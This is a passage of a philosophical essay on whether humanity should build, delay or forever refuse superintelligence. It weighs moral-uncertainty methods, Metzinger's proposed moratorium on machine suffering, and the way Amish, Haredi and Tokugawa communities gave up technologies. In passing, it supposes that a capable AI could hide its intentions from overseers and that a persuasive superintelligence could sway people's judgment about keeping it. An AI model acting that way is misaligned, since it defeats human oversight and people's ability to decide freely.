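One experiment could test for both a bias towards the status quo and a bias towards the new. Researchers would describe two worlds in equal detail, one with a safe superintelligence and one with only narrower AI. They would tell half the participants that they live in the first world and may move to the second for free, and tell the other half the reverse. If people in both groups tend to stay, they have a bias towards the status quo, or at least an attachment of the kind Nebel defends. If they tend to leave, they are biased towards the new. If most people in both groups choose the same world, neither bias explains their choice. The researchers could also compare AI developers with the public, since developers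 may be drawn to new technology and also earn their living from it.

It is also no longer obvious which side status quo bias favours. In a laboratory experiment with money lotteries, Costa-Gomes and Gerasimou (2020), in *Status Quo Bias and the Decoy Effect*, found that making a risky lottery the default led some people to seek risks they would otherwise have avoided. Companies are already trying to build superintelligence and will continue unless stopped. People who think a ban is too drastic a change may likewise be accepting a risk because it is the default.

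## Moral uncertainty as a reason to wait and a reason to build

A person without status quo bias can still be unsure whether Ben is right that building a superintelligence would wrong people. Philosophers call this moral uncertainty, meaning uncertainty about which moral view is true rather than about the facts. Proving that a superintelligence was safe wouldn't remove it. Governments and companies still have to choose what to do in the meantime, and letting the work continue is one of the choices.

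### Rules for choosing when unsure

The simplest rule for acting under moral uncertainty is to follow the view you think is most likely. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord object in *Moral Uncertainty* (2020) that the result depends on how you divide up the views. Suppose Sophie can save ten people by killing one. She is 60% confident in utilitarianism, which requires the killing, and 40% confident in a view that forbids it. She notices that utilitarianism comes in two slightly different versions and gives each 30%. The view that forbids killing is now the most likely, so under the rule she should refuse, although she is still 60% confident that she ought to kill.

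Sophie could instead choose whichever act is most likely to be right, but this ignores how much is at stake. In another of their examples, Susan must decide how to divide medicine between a human being and a chimpanzee, and doesn't know whether chimpanzees matter morally. Giving it all to one patient risks doing something extremely wrong, while splitting it is slightly wrong whichever view is true. Most people would tell her to split it, even though that is certain not to be the best act.

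MacAskill and colleagues recommend maximising expected choiceworthiness, at least when we can compare the stakes across moral views. An option's choiceworthiness is the strength of the reasons for choosing it. You score each option on each view, multiply each score by your confidence in that view, add up the results for each option and choose the one with the highest total. Decision theorists already treat uncertainty about facts this way, and it would be arbitrary to treat moral uncertainty differently.

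### Build now, wait or never build

Imagine a voter who is 40% confident that we should aim for the greatest total welfare, counting everyone who could ever live. She is 30% confident that we should care only about people now alive. She gives the remaining 30% to a bioconservative constraint that forbids anyone from overriding the human condition without people's consent. She also thinks that a superintelligence built today would have a 20% chance of killing everyone, and that fifty years of research would cut that chance to 5%.

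In the table, never building scores zero on every view. A score of 100 is the gain from a superintelligence that is certain to go well.

| View | Confidence | Build now | Wait 50 years, then build | Never build |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total welfare | 40% | 80 | 95 | 0 |
| People now alive | 30% | 79 | 27 | 0 |
| Bioconservative constraint | 30% | −100 | −40 | 0 |
| Expected score | | 25.7 | 34.1 | 0 |

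On total welfare, extinction and never building both lose nearly all possible value, so the scores are just the chances of survival. The scores for people now alive come from the life expectancies in Bostrom's timing model, in which about 29% of them would still be alive in fifty years. The scores for the constraint are made up, with building now counted as a grave wrong and building in fifty years as a smaller one because there would be time to ask people first.

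Waiting has the highest expected score. If the voter then decides that asking people would make little difference, because one generation can't consent on behalf of the next, she changes the constraint's score for waiting from −40 to −80. The expected score for waiting falls to 22.1, and building becomes the best option.

She has made the constraint stricter, yet the method, oddly, now recommends the act that is most wrong under it. This makes sense because, if building later is almost as wrong as building now, the constraint gives her little reason to wait, and the case for waiting then depends on the other views.

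### Comparing stakes across views

The table scores the largest gain or wrong on each view at 100, and the answer depends heavily on this choice. Building now comes out best if the voter cuts the constraint's original scores to a third, and never building comes out best if she multiplies them by four. She can therefore get any of the three answers without changing her confidence in any view.

Some philosophers think there is no correct rate for converting the strength of reasons from one moral view to another, because each view has its own units. MacAskill and colleagues answer that we often compare strength across views without trouble. For example, we understand what it means to say that James thinks extramarital sex is a minor wrong and Jane thinks it is an abomination.

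Others would give every moral view the same range of scores, much as every citizen has one vote. This has a strange result when someone comes to believe that animals matter as well as people. She should conclude that more is at stake in the world than she thought, but if both views must have the same range, she has to conclude that people matter less than she thought.

The same reasoning applies to future people. The total view and the view that counts only people now alive can agree about how much a living person matters, and MacAskill and colleagues cite them as a case where the comparison is obvious. The stakes should then be far larger on the total view, so the table understates them.

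Correcting this lets the total view determine the choice. If its stakes are a million times larger, a voter with 0.1% confidence in it and 99.9% in the view that counts only people now alive should still wait fifty years to cut the risk. The philosopher Brian Hedden described a similar case, with a conclusion he thinks is crazy. Someone can raise the world's population from 6 billion to 24 billion by halving average happiness. If she compares total and average happiness in the most natural way, she should do it unless she is more than 99.9999999916% confident that only the average matters.

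Absolute constraints cause even more trouble. Suppose Doug can save ten lives by telling a lie, and he is 99% confident that he should. If the remaining 1% belongs to a view on which lying is infinitely wrong, then by this calculation he must not lie. Likewise, anyone with a little confidence that building a superintelligence is infinitely wrong would have to refuse to build it, whatever cures it offered. But they should also have a little confidence that leaving people to die is infinitely wrong, and then the calculation gives no answer.

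MacAskill and colleagues reply that factual uncertainty causes the same problem, since there is some small chance that going to church leads to an infinitely good heaven. They expect one solution to work for both. They also suggest that we might treat an absolute view as only ranking options, without measuring how much worse one is than another. This is a fair defence of treating moral and factual uncertainty alike, but it does little to help the voter, whose answer depends on how she handles absolute views.

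### Letting the views bargain

Newberry and Ord (2021), in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, develop an idea of Bostrom's that avoids putting every view on one scale. You imagine a parliament in which each moral view has delegates in proportion to your confidence in it. The delegates negotiate and then vote, expecting each option's chance of winning to equal its share of the votes. Even a large party therefore has a reason to make a deal with a small one. (The option with the most votes actually wins, but the delegates don't know this.)

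They illustrate the methods with Kira, who is choosing dinner and is unsure how much animals matter. If she follows the view she thinks most likely, she orders the pork pie. If she picks the dish most likely to be permissible, she orders linguine with clams. Maximising expected choiceworthiness probably recommends the lentil curry, and so does the parliament, because no delegate would strongly object to it.

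In the voter's parliament, 40 delegates would start by supporting a fifty-year wait, 30 would support building now and 30 would support never building. The delegates for people now alive expect a score of 34.5 from a vote on those lines but only 27 from a guaranteed wait, so they would reject a simple agreement to wait. The delegates for total welfare would score 95 with a guaranteed wait, up from an expected 62, so they could offer concessions such as a shorter wait or a large budget for research on ageing. The delegates for the constraint would also do slightly better, at −40 instead of −46. A delay with conditions is therefore a likely outcome.

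A view doesn't get more delegates for assigning higher stakes, so absolute views can't dominate. But Newberry and Ord admit that the parliament can prefer one option to a second, the second to a third, and the third to the first. If it decides issues one at a time, it can also make a series of decisions that is worse, by every view's standards, than another series it could have made. This is a drawback for a ban that politicians would have to reconsider every few years.

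A related approach divides resources instead of votes. In *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant discuss donors who split their money between charities in proportion to their confidence in the moral views that favor each one. The decision to build a superintelligence can't be split this way, but a government could divide its budget between safety research, medicine that uses narrower AI, and help for practices that people want to keep.

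### Minds whose moral status we can't judge

The scores so far cover only effects on humans, but a superintelligence might itself matter morally. If it could suffer, building it might be wrong even if every human benefited, and people might not be able to tell whether it could.

*Artificial Suffering* (2021), by the German philosopher Thomas Metzinger, called for a worldwide moratorium until 2050 on research that aims at artificial consciousness or knowingly risks it. He fears an "explosion of negative phenomenology", a vast increase in experiences that the beings having them would avoid if they could. He thinks evolution has already caused one such explosion, in animals. Conscious machines could one day far outnumber the people on Earth.

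He argues that we shouldn't risk a dramatic and irrevocable increase in suffering without very good reasons. We can't calculate this risk because we have no good theory of consciousness, or of what suffering would be in a machine. He concludes that taking the risk is unethical until we understand much more.

Metzinger also warns that companies might profit from machines that suffer, if suffering made the machines learn faster. Jonas's rule of giving priority to the bad forecast would support the ban, but Metzinger also relies on the value claim that preventing suffering matters more than increasing happiness. Someone who weighed them equally would have to count the chance that the machines would be happy. On the total view, the prospect of billions of contented digital minds would be a reason to build them.

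A critical reply, *Questioning the Moratorium on Synthetic Phenomenology* (2024), argues that Metzinger's proposal is unsound as formulated and rests on a category error. If the error is to speak of machines suffering at all, the critic has to be nearly certain that they can't. Metzinger claims only that nobody knows whether conscious machines will appear, and he allows that there may still be none centuries from now.

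Metzinger's ban would not necessarily cover superintelligence. He points out that intelligence and consciousness needn't go together, so a fairly simple machine might suffer terribly while a brilliant one felt nothing. He also lists conditions that any suffering being must meet, including being conscious and having a conscious model of itself. A superintelligence built to fail one of these conditions couldn't suffer, but engineers don't know how to check this, and Metzinger admits that the research needed to find out might produce the first machine that suffers.

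AI companies already have to decide how to act under this uncertainty. Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026), effective 12 November, forbids abuse or cruelty toward its models that is both sustained and needless, as Shanklin (2026) reported in *Anthropic bans 'sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior'*. The rule applies only in extreme cases, and the company has said it is highly uncertain whether its models have moral status, according to Business Standard's *Can AI 'feel' pain?* (2026).

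The rule resembles Susan's decision to split the medicine, because it inconveniences users very little if the models feel nothing and prevents some harm if they do. But Harkness (2026) warns in *Anthropic's Claude cruelty policy risks humanising AI* that people who come to think of chatbots as persons may trust them too much or neglect their friends for them, so even a small precaution can do harm. The rule also covers only a small part of what might be wrong. If the models do have moral status, how their makers train, copy and delete them probably matters much more than rude messages from users.

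Uncertainty about moral status gets harder to manage as machines become more capable. A company can withdraw a chatbot if it discovers that the chatbot suffers. If people depended on a superintelligence for medicine and food, they might be unable to stop using it, and if they had made billions of copies, switching them off might itself be a terrible wrong. This is a good reason to study the moral status of machines before building a superintelligence, but a weaker reason never to build one, because people may learn how to determine whether a machine has moral status.

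### What permanent refusal would give up

A decision never to build superintelligence can also be irreversible. If people destroyed the knowledge needed to build it, or set up a world government that could suppress the work indefinitely, their descendants might be unable to change course even if they became sure the decision was a mistake.

The middle option in the voter's table commits people to building after fifty years, but they could instead wait and then decide. Suppose that by then they will have learned which view is true. They would refuse if the constraint turned out to be right and build otherwise, so the constraint's score for waiting rises from −40 to 0. The expected score for waiting rises from 34.1 to 46.1, while never building still scores zero. Economists call this 12-point gain option value, the value of being able to decide later with better information.

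It also deals with the odd result about the stricter constraint. If building in fifty years would score −80, a voter who expects to know by then whether the constraint is right still gets 46.1 from waiting, because she won't build if it is.

MacAskill and colleagues show that even a small chance of changing your mind about ethics can be worth a lot when the stakes are high, though nobody will know the truth for certain in fifty years. They imagine a philanthropist with $10 million who can fund malaria nets or campaigns to get hens out of cages. She is 99% confident that freeing hens from cages has no value and 1% confident that freeing one hen is worth a hundredth of a year of healthy human life. On their figures, she should be willing to spend up to $3.7 million on top of her budget to find out which view is true, because the campaigns would be by far the better cause if the 1% view were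 right. They note that foundations almost never pay to answer such questions.

This argument favours delay over building now only if people use the delay to learn more. If they spend fifty years on other things, they get the downsides of waiting without most of the benefit.

At the present rate, some 3.1 billion people would die during a fifty-year delay. Those whom a safe superintelligence could have saved would die just as if it had never been built. Other dangers would also continue. If they carry a one-in-a-thousand chance of extinction each year, the chance over fifty years is nearly 5%, which cancels about a third of the safety that the voter hoped to gain by waiting.

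There is also a moral argument for building superintelligence. People were wrong about slavery for thousands of years, and they are probably wrong about something just as serious today. A superintelligence might notice contradictions in our moral beliefs, imagine more fully than we can how our actions affect others, or find arguments that nobody has thought of. If our worst mistakes come from not thinking well enough, never building one might mean choosing to keep making them.

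The argument that a superintelligence could help resolve our moral uncertainty should carry some weight, but it has two weaknesses. First, there is no agreed way to check a moral argument, as there is for a mathematical proof, so people might accept a bad one because the machine was persuasive. Second, if the question is whether building a superintelligence is wrong, building one to find out may mean committing the wrong before learning the answer. Narrower AI that helps philosophers work through arguments would avoid the second problem, though it might be less useful.

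### The long reflection

Toby Ord, who co-wrote *Moral Uncertainty* and helped devise the reversal test, has proposed a much longer pause. In *The Precipice* (2020), he suggests that humanity should first reduce the risk of destroying itself to a very low level. It should then spend a long time working out what kind of future would be best, and avoid irreversible steps until it is confident about them. He calls this period the long reflection.

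Ord defends waiting to build advanced technology, but he opposes never building it. He thinks that permanently giving up technological progress would itself be an existential catastrophe, because humanity would never fulfil its potential.

The economist Robin Hanson criticised the idea in a 2021 blog post. He thought that holding everybody back from large changes for so long would take something like a world government, and that such a powerful government might not want the period to end. Someone who opposes building a superintelligence because it would concentrate power should take this seriously, because preventing one could concentrate power as well.

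Reflection may also be a poor way to learn some things. Opponents of IVF changed their minds partly because of how the children turned out, which they couldn't have learned by thinking harder. Centuries of debate about life with a superintelligence might leave people as divided as they are now. But some moral questions don't require such experience. For example, people can decide that a machine's suffering would matter without building a machine that suffers.

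Ord's plan to reach safety first and reflect afterwards also raises a problem, because Bostrom expects a superintelligence to be one of the best protections against other dangers. If Bostrom is right, people might have to build one before they had time to reflect on whether they should. They can reflect first if other measures, such as better control of dangerous pathogens, make them safe.

### How a temporary ban could become permanent

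Some critics doubt that a pause in AI development would end, even though many of its supporters want it to. Politicians might require proof that a superintelligence is safe before they end the pause, and such proof may be impossible if a capable AI can hide its intentions. Other groups, such as workers who fear for their jobs, might also want the pause to continue. After a few decades, most voters would never have known a time without it.

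A long ban could also make lifting it look more dangerous. The price of computing has halved roughly every two or three years since 1945. If this continued through a fifty-year ban, a training run that now costs $1 billion would cost at most $10,000. Once the ban ended, AI might advance as much in months as it otherwise would have in decades. Officials who foresaw this might keep extending the ban.

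Cheap computing would also make the ban harder to enforce. Today inspectors might need to watch only a limited number of data centres. If thousands of small firms could afford to train a superintelligence, governments would have to watch all of them in every country and might restrict the publication of research. The critics fear that enforcement would require a worldwide police state.

These two worries work against each other to some extent. A ban is unlikely to last for centuries if any country could get very rich by breaking it. It would be most likely to last if one power could enforce it everywhere, and such a power could also stop people from changing their minds. So the chance that a ban becomes permanent depends a great deal on who enforces it and how.

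Some past moratoriums were temporary, and others led to lasting bans. In 1974 biologists voluntarily paused some experiments that combined DNA from different species, and they resumed them once they had agreed on rules for containing the organisms. A pause in nuclear testing began in 1958 and countries later broke it, but the 1963 treaty that followed, which bans testing above ground, is still in force. The treaty has lasted partly because few people see any benefit in testing bombs above ground. Many people would see a benefit in superintelligence, so a ban on it would have more opponents.

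The voter can use her table to decide how much risk to accept that a fifty-year wait becomes a permanent ban, which scores zero. On the original figures, building now becomes the better choice once that risk passes about 25%. If she expects people to learn which view is true during the wait, she can accept a risk of up to about 44%. Someone who cares only about total welfare can accept no more than 16%.

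These figures are only as reliable as the scores behind them, but they give supporters of a pause a reason to care about how it would end. The Future of Life Institute's statement sets conditions for lifting its ban but no date. Metzinger proposed a date and wanted governments and researchers to fund work that could justify lifting the ban earlier or extending it. But the date might arrive before anyone knows how to build a superintelligence safely. A legislature could make its ban lapse unless it voted every ten years to renew it, but then a budget dispute might end the ban.

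## Communities that deliberately give up technologies

Some communities have long done without technologies that their neighbours use. The Amish, a Christian group in North America, don't own cars or televisions, and many Haredi rabbis now forbid or restrict AI. In the seventeenth century, Japan's rulers tightly controlled guns. Nobody has lived for decades under a ban on superintelligence, but these cases help show whether people can give up a useful technology and whether they lose anything by doing so.

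### How the Amish decide

The Amish trace their churches to Jakob Ammann, a Swiss Anabaptist of the 1690s, and have no headquarters or national leader. Each church district, a congregation of 20 to 40 households, has its own rules, called the Ordnung, which are usually unwritten. In *You hold the whole world in your hand*, Nolt (2015) explains that members review these rules twice a year, before communion. Every baptised man and woman has an equal vote. A bishop can speed up or slow down a change, but he can't decide it for the church.

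According to Elizabethtown College's *Technology*, the Amish reject televisions, radios and personal computers but use many other devices selectively. Outsiders often think they reject technology altogether. Nolt interviewed an Amish man who holds patents and runs a workshop full of modern machines but rejects mobile phones.

Amish churches mainly worry that a device will make people independent of one another. An Amish publication that Nolt quotes says using a car is "hardly wrong in itself", but that free use of cars sends members of a family off in different directions. Many Amish people will therefore ride in a car but not own one. In *Technological Prudence*, Miller (2024) describes a Maryland farmer who shares a telephone with two other families, two minutes' walk from his house, and hires a neighbour with a van to take his family to visit relatives. Although this can look like hypocrisy,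 having to ask for a lift serves the church's aims because people make fewer trips and continue to depend on their neighbours.

The Amish also value limits for their own sake. An Amish bishop told Nolt that people were not meant to work around the clock, and that a farmer has to stop when his horse gets tired.

The telephone shows how a district's rules develop. In the early 1900s, Amish families in Lancaster County, Pennsylvania, installed telephones at home. Gossip over the lines led to quarrels, and in 1910 the families disconnected their phones together. They thought people misunderstood each other when they couldn't see the speaker's face. But phones were useful for calling a doctor or a vet, so groups of families put up shared booths at the ends of farm lanes. Business owners later moved phones closer to their shops. Some still advertise a half-hour each morning when they will be by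 the phone.

Mobile phones reopened the argument. Amish builders began using them in the early 1990s on sites without landlines, and some districts accepted them as a kind of business phone. Later phones came with cameras and internet access. Some districts in Illinois, Indiana and Pennsylvania decided that members should swap them for cordless phones that connect to the mobile network but can't send texts or open websites. In *How the Amish Let Technology in Without Letting It Take Over*, Ems describes a similar "black-box phone" that plugs into a car's cigarette lighter. Work crews share it, everyone nearby can hear the conversation, and it is too bulky for a pocket.

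Ems, who studied Amish communities for three years, concluded that they care little about how a device works and a great deal about what it will do to the community. She also met many people who owned a mobile phone despite their church's rule against it.

The Amish method depends on being able to stop. The Lancaster families tried telephones for some years, saw the quarrels that followed and disconnected them. People couldn't disconnect a superintelligence that had killed them, and might find it very hard to disconnect one that ran their hospitals. An Amish businessman who warned young people about smartphones said that people need one another's advice to choose well, and that a phone lets each person choose alone, where nobody can see. A persuasive superintelligence could likewise weaken people's ability to judge whether to keep it. So a community that used the Amish test would have to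 apply it to superintelligence in advance, without the trial that usually makes the test reliable.

### Amish people who use AI

Some Amish people already use AI. For *Why the Amish Are Falling in Love With AI*, Erik German (2026) visited Daniel Wengerd, a minister in Holmes County, Ohio, who had used ChatGPT to help write a Valentine's note to his wife. Wengerd's church forbids smartphones and social media but allows flip phones and filtered internet access. His relative Lewis, whose church also bans smartphones, called ChatGPT's phone number from his flip phone to research a digging machine for work.

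Few other Amish people seem to have tried generative AI. Amish America's *1-800-CHATGPT* cites a local expert who estimates that fewer than half of the Amish in Holmes County have internet access and that fewer than 10% of those have tried generative AI. That would be fewer than 2,000 people in a settlement of about 40,000. Many districts may not have discussed AI, so it is too early to say whether the Amish will accept it.

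### Haredi rulings on AI

Haredi leaders have responded faster. Sapir's *Jewish Technophobia* records that 25 prominent rabbis signed a ban on AI chatbots in June 2023. In July 2025 the Karlin-Stolin community, one of many Hasidic groups within the Haredi world, forbade teenagers to use AI alone. The community told adults to use AI only to find specific information they needed, not for entertainment, according to the news site Israel National News.

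In January 2026 more than a dozen senior rabbis met in Lakewood, New Jersey, and planned a communal fast against AI. Keene reports their reasons in *These rabbis are making a case against AI. Will anyone listen?* They feared that people who got used to agreeable chatbots would find it harder to live with spouses who disagreed with them. They also prize *ameilut*, the toil of studying the Torah. "It's the process," one Haredi leader told Keene. In their view, a man who got a commentary for the Sabbath meal from AI would have skipped the toil that made it holy.

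The rabbis' argument about toil would apply even to a machine that never made a mistake. Binyamin Chuta, a rabbi in Israel, made a similar point about religious rulings. He expects AI to improve, but he told Spiriton (2026, *The Haredim's New, Liberal Friend*) that even an infallible AI would be "a rabbi that gives permission for everything", because it would list every opinion and let people pick the easiest. These objections are good reasons for a student or a believer not to use a superintelligence for certain things, but they don't show that nobody should use one to design vaccines.

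The Gur Hasidim drew nearly this distinction in February 2026. *Gur Hasidim prohibit use of artificial intelligence* (Israel National News, 2026) reported that their rabbis had called AI "the evil inclination of our generation" and banned all conversation with it, even for work, but permitted supervised use of some tools that only produce outputs, such as pictures. A society could adopt a similar rule for a superintelligence, using the medicines it develops but never asking its advice. This would answer a worry like Pope Leo's, that people might stop needing one another, without giving up most of the cures. But the rule would be hard to enforce, since many people would want the advice.

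Haredi rulings have had limited success. Byron (2026), in *The Jewish Case Against AI*, notes that the Lakewood decisions did not bind other Haredim, some of whom mocked the rulings. Spiriton's news organisation tested a strictly filtered computer in an Israeli Haredi city and bypassed the filter within minutes. A Haredi man told her that almost everyone in his conservative community had internet access, and that some of his friends had removed their filters because the filters made AI useless for work. In the United States, a rabbi wrote in Yated Ne'eman's *Our Alternative To AI* that people now bring him questions that begin with what ChatGPT told them.

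About 40,000 Haredi men filled a New York baseball stadium in 2012 to hear rabbis denounce the internet. An anthropologist told Keene that the leaders first wanted a total ban but settled for filters, and that many Haredi families now make a living selling things online.

Jacob J. Schacter, a rabbi whose views appear in Mosaic's *Why a Group of Rabbis Banned ChatGPT* (2024), claims that humanity has never chosen not to create something it could create. "Never" is too strong, since scientists have cloned monkeys but nobody is known to have cloned a person. Still, cloning a person would benefit few people, whereas a superintelligence could make its owners rich.

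The leaks in Haredi communities are weaker evidence against a ban on superintelligence than they seem. Rabbis have to keep out a product that others have already built and anyone can reach by telephone. For now, governments that want to prevent a superintelligence only have to stop the few companies that could build one.

### Japan and the gun

Portuguese traders brought guns to Japan in 1543, and Japanese smiths were soon making them in large numbers. Armies used them to great effect in the civil wars that followed. In *Giving Up the Gun* (1979), Noel Perrin, a professor of English, argued that Japan then gave up guns, which no other country had done. After the Tokugawa family took power in 1603, the government brought gunsmiths under central control, licensed their sales and ordered fewer and fewer guns, and warriors went back to the sword. Perrin thought they disliked a weapon that let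 a farmer kill a trained swordsman from a distance. He hoped the story would encourage people who wanted to give up nuclear weapons.

Historians have corrected much of this. Lords kept guns in their armouries, and samurai went on studying gunnery. David Howell's "The Social Life of Firearms in Tokugawa Japan" (2009) describes how guns spread through the countryside, where farmers used them to protect crops from boar and deer. Soldiers' use of guns fell mainly because Japan had little fighting between 1638 and the 1850s.

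Japan kept the gun, but its gunsmiths went on making much the same matchlocks for two centuries while European gunsmiths moved on to better designs. This is closer to capping AI at roughly its present level than to abandoning it. The cap lasted because one government ruled the country, kept most foreigners out and faced no serious enemy. In 1853 an American fleet arrived with far better weapons, and within fifteen years Japanese armies were fighting a civil war with imported rifles. A country that stopped developing AI while others continued would risk a similar surprise.

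### Are people worse off without the technology?

The Amish population is growing. Elizabethtown College's *Amish Population Profile 2026* (2026) estimates that 421,200 Amish people lived in 3,285 districts across North America in June 2026, and that the population had grown 32% since 2017. On average, at least 85% of Amish children join the church as young adults, and the population doubles about every 20 years.

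Most people who grow up Amish decide to stay, which counts in favour of Amish life. But leaving is hard, because Amish children usually finish school after eighth grade, at about 14, and churches may shun members who break their baptismal vows. Some people may also stay because they know little about the alternatives. Malki, a 21-year-old who left a closed Hasidic community, told Spiriton that she had grown up believing everyone outside was monstrous, and that talking to AI helped her see otherwise.

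Hardly any outsiders join the Amish, so nearly all their population growth comes from large families. Most people keep the form of transport they grew up with, whether buggies or cars. Attachment or status quo bias would produce this pattern whichever way of life was better.

Surveys give more direct evidence. Robert Biswas-Diener, Joar Vittersø and Ed Diener asked members of three groups to rate their life satisfaction from 1 to 7, with 4 as neutral. Their 2005 paper, reprinted in Diener's *Culture and Well-Being* (2009), gives these results.

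| Group | People surveyed | Average life satisfaction | Share above neutral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maasai herders in Kenya | 127 | 5.4 | 98% |
| Inughuit in Greenland | 179 | 5.0 | 83% |
| Amish in Illinois | 52 | 4.4 | 61% |

Most of the Amish were therefore at least mildly satisfied. *The Subjective Well-Being of Small Societies* (Biswas-Diener, 2018) adds that they scored lower than students in 30 of 31 countries in an earlier survey. Biswas-Diener suspects that modesty explains part of this. The Amish rated their satisfaction with their food at 6.4, their friends at 6.1 and their families at 5.9, but themselves at only 4.2, perhaps because they think it sinful to be pleased with oneself.

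These figures conflict with a popular claim that the Amish are as happy as America's richest people, with both groups scoring 5.8. Slate Star Codex's *Are The Amish Unhappy?* traced the claim to another paper, which cited the 2005 study before it was published, and found that the published version doesn't include the claim. Another criticism in the post is that middle-aged Amish adults were compared with students, who tend to be happier. The survey covered only 52 Amish people, many of whom the researchers met through personal introductions, so it can't show whether the Amish are happier or less happy than their neighbours.

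Surveys of the Inughuit allow a comparison over time. When Vittersø worked in one of their villages in 1989 and 1990, it had no electricity or television, and 19 people rated their satisfaction at 5.0 on average. The later survey found the same average across several villages, though many homes had by then acquired electricity, running water and central heating. The researchers concluded that modern technology had probably not changed satisfaction much. The first sample was tiny, but if they are right, electricity may have done little for people's lives, or people may have got used to it and raised their standards.

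If people adjust in this way, their contentment can't show that they have lost nothing. The Maasai were the most satisfied of the three groups, yet Scientific American's *The Many Faces of Happiness* reports that they rated their health and access to medical care lower than people in modern societies. When Biswas-Diener asked Maasai people for bad memories from the previous day, several mentioned sick or hungry children. A mother whose baby dies of a disease that a vaccine would have prevented has suffered a terrible loss, even if she rates her life a 5 ten years later.

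Life-satisfaction surveys also question only the living, so they don't measure how long people live. Suppose people in two villages rate their lives at 5, but live to 50 in one and to 80 in the other. The villages look equally well off, although people in the second get thirty more satisfying years. Bostrom expects most of the benefit of superintelligence to come from longer lives, which a survey of average satisfaction would miss.

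The surveys do support Jonas's view that people can live good, complete lives without the latest technology. They are evidence against the claim that life without superintelligence would be miserable.

### A whole world that refuses

Communities like the Amish can give up technologies with little harm to themselves because the society around them has kept those technologies. In 2014 measles infected 383 people in Ohio, nearly all of them Amish, in a community where many people were unvaccinated. Health workers vaccinated more than 10,000 people, and the outbreak ended within about four months. In Lancaster County, Amish and Mennonite families helped build a clinic where doctors use genetic tests to find inherited diseases in babies. The American army protects the Amish, who refuse military service, and the Israeli army protects Haredi men, most of whom have not served.

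An Amish farmer who hires a driver gives up much less than he would if nobody had invented the car. If the whole world refused superintelligence, there would be no neighbours to supply its medicines, though narrower AI might supply some of them.

A young Amish woman who wants a telephone in her kitchen can leave the community, though she may lose a great deal by doing so. If every country agreed not to build a superintelligence, a patient with dementia who hoped it would find a treatment couldn't move to a country that had one. The Amish also choose only for themselves and their children, and don't stop their neighbours from driving, but a worldwide ban would bind billions of people who had never agreed to it.

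A district that has given up telephones can also easily reverse its decision, because shops still sell them, whereas a world that had refused superintelligence would first have to finish inventing it.

These differences make a worldwide refusal harder to justify than an Amish one. But building a superintelligence would also impose its effects on people who didn't want it, including any risk that it kills everyone. Amish families don't own cars, yet they share the roads with them, and drivers sometimes kill people in buggies. According to Israel National News, the leader of the Satmar Hasidim said in May 2026 that his community used to protect itself by keeping computers and smartphones out of the home, but that with AI "there is no such solution" because people can reach it from any phone. AI may also change the work of people who never use it. An opinion article in Israel National News,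 *Will AI block haredim from entering the high tech world?* (2026), asks whether the state is training Haredim for jobs that AI will soon eliminate.

Building a superintelligence and banning it would both impose a choice on people who disagree, but if the superintelligence were safe, a ban would restrict people more. The owners of a safe superintelligence could leave the Amish alone, and could even make the roads safer for buggies, whereas a worldwide ban would leave nobody free to have one. This is a good reason to think that building a safe superintelligence would respect people's different choices better than forbidding it.

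But the Amish would then live as they wished only because the superintelligence's owners let them. They already depend on other people's tolerance to some extent. In 1972 the United States Supreme Court ruled that Wisconsin could not force Amish parents to keep their children in school past eighth grade. Had the parents lost, they could have moved to another state or country, or tried to persuade voters to change the law. People who refused a superintelligence might have nowhere to move and little chance of persuading its owners.

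## Do these views amount to a theory of value?

The Amish refuse to own cars without claiming that a world with cars is no better than a world without them. The claim that humanity would lose nothing by never building superintelligence does compare worlds in this way, so it needs a theory of value, an account of which outcomes are better than others. Few of the writers who defend limits on technology offer one.

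### What remains of each objection in the safe case

The table shows what each writer could still object to if superintelligence were safe, benefited people and stayed under human control.

| Writer | What remains in the safe case | Kind of objection |
|---|---|---|
| Jonas | People may not hand their responsibility over to a machine | Constraint on some uses |
| Joy | Almost nothing | None |
| Sandel | The drive to mastery, and the humility and solidarity it costs | Character, and partly value |
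| Kass | Repugnance, if it persists | Constraint |
| Fukuyama | Much longer lives would hold back political change | Value, but only for one use |
| Habermas | Nobody may design another person | Constraint on one use |
| Religious writers | People may not give away their stewardship of the world, and may stop needing one another | Mostly constraint, some value |
| Cohen | Existing things have extra value | Value, where superintelligence replaces something |

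Only Fukuyama and Cohen are left with objections that are mainly about value, and neither applies to every safe superintelligence. Fukuyama's applies only if people use it to live much longer, and Cohen's applies only where it replaces something valuable.

Sandel is the hardest to place. In a 2004 talk included in Pew Research Center's *The Pursuit of Perfection*, he said the fundamental question about a memory drug was "whether we should aspire to it in the first place". That question could be about the character of people who want the drug, but he also said the drive to mastery may destroy our appreciation of life's gifts. If that appreciation is good, losing it makes the world worse in that respect. He didn't estimate how much worse, so we can't tell whether he would rank a world without superintelligence above one with safe superintelligence.

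### Three ways to defend refusal

Let H be the human world without superintelligence, though perhaps with narrower AI, and S the world with a safe superintelligence. Someone who would refuse S can make one of three claims.

| Claim | In symbols | Is forgoing S a loss? |
|---|---|---|
| The human world is at least as good | H ≥ S | No |
| Nobody can rank the two worlds, even as equals | Neither H ≥ S nor S ≥ H | No |
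| S is better, but people may not build it | S > H | Yes |

"No loss" means no loss overall. A woman who becomes a musician instead of a lawyer gives up a good salary, but the life she chose may be no worse.

Ben opposed the dam because of a promise, so he makes the claim in the last row and concedes the loss. Anna thinks the river is worth at least as much as the dam, so she has to defend one of the other two claims.

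### Adding one more cure

Suppose Anna says that H and S are exactly equal in value. A version of S that also cured hay fever, but was otherwise the same, would be better than S and therefore better than H, so refusing it would be a loss. It is hard to believe that so small an improvement could decide the case against the human world.

She might say instead that H is better than S by some margin, which one more cure wouldn't close but a thousand might. If so, her claim holds only for a superintelligence with modest benefits. To avoid that limit, she could say that no number of cures would be enough. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* (2007) reports that the philosopher James Griffin calls this "trumping", where any amount of one value outranks any amount of another. But people don't treat self-government this way. Voters let unelected regulators decide which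 medicines pharmacies may sell, and few would take the decision back if thousands of patients would die as a result.

Griffin also describes a weaker view, on which *enough* of one value outranks any amount of another. Anna could say that a basic share in running our own lives outranks any number of cures. This view is much more plausible, but people who kept control of a superintelligence could still have that basic share.

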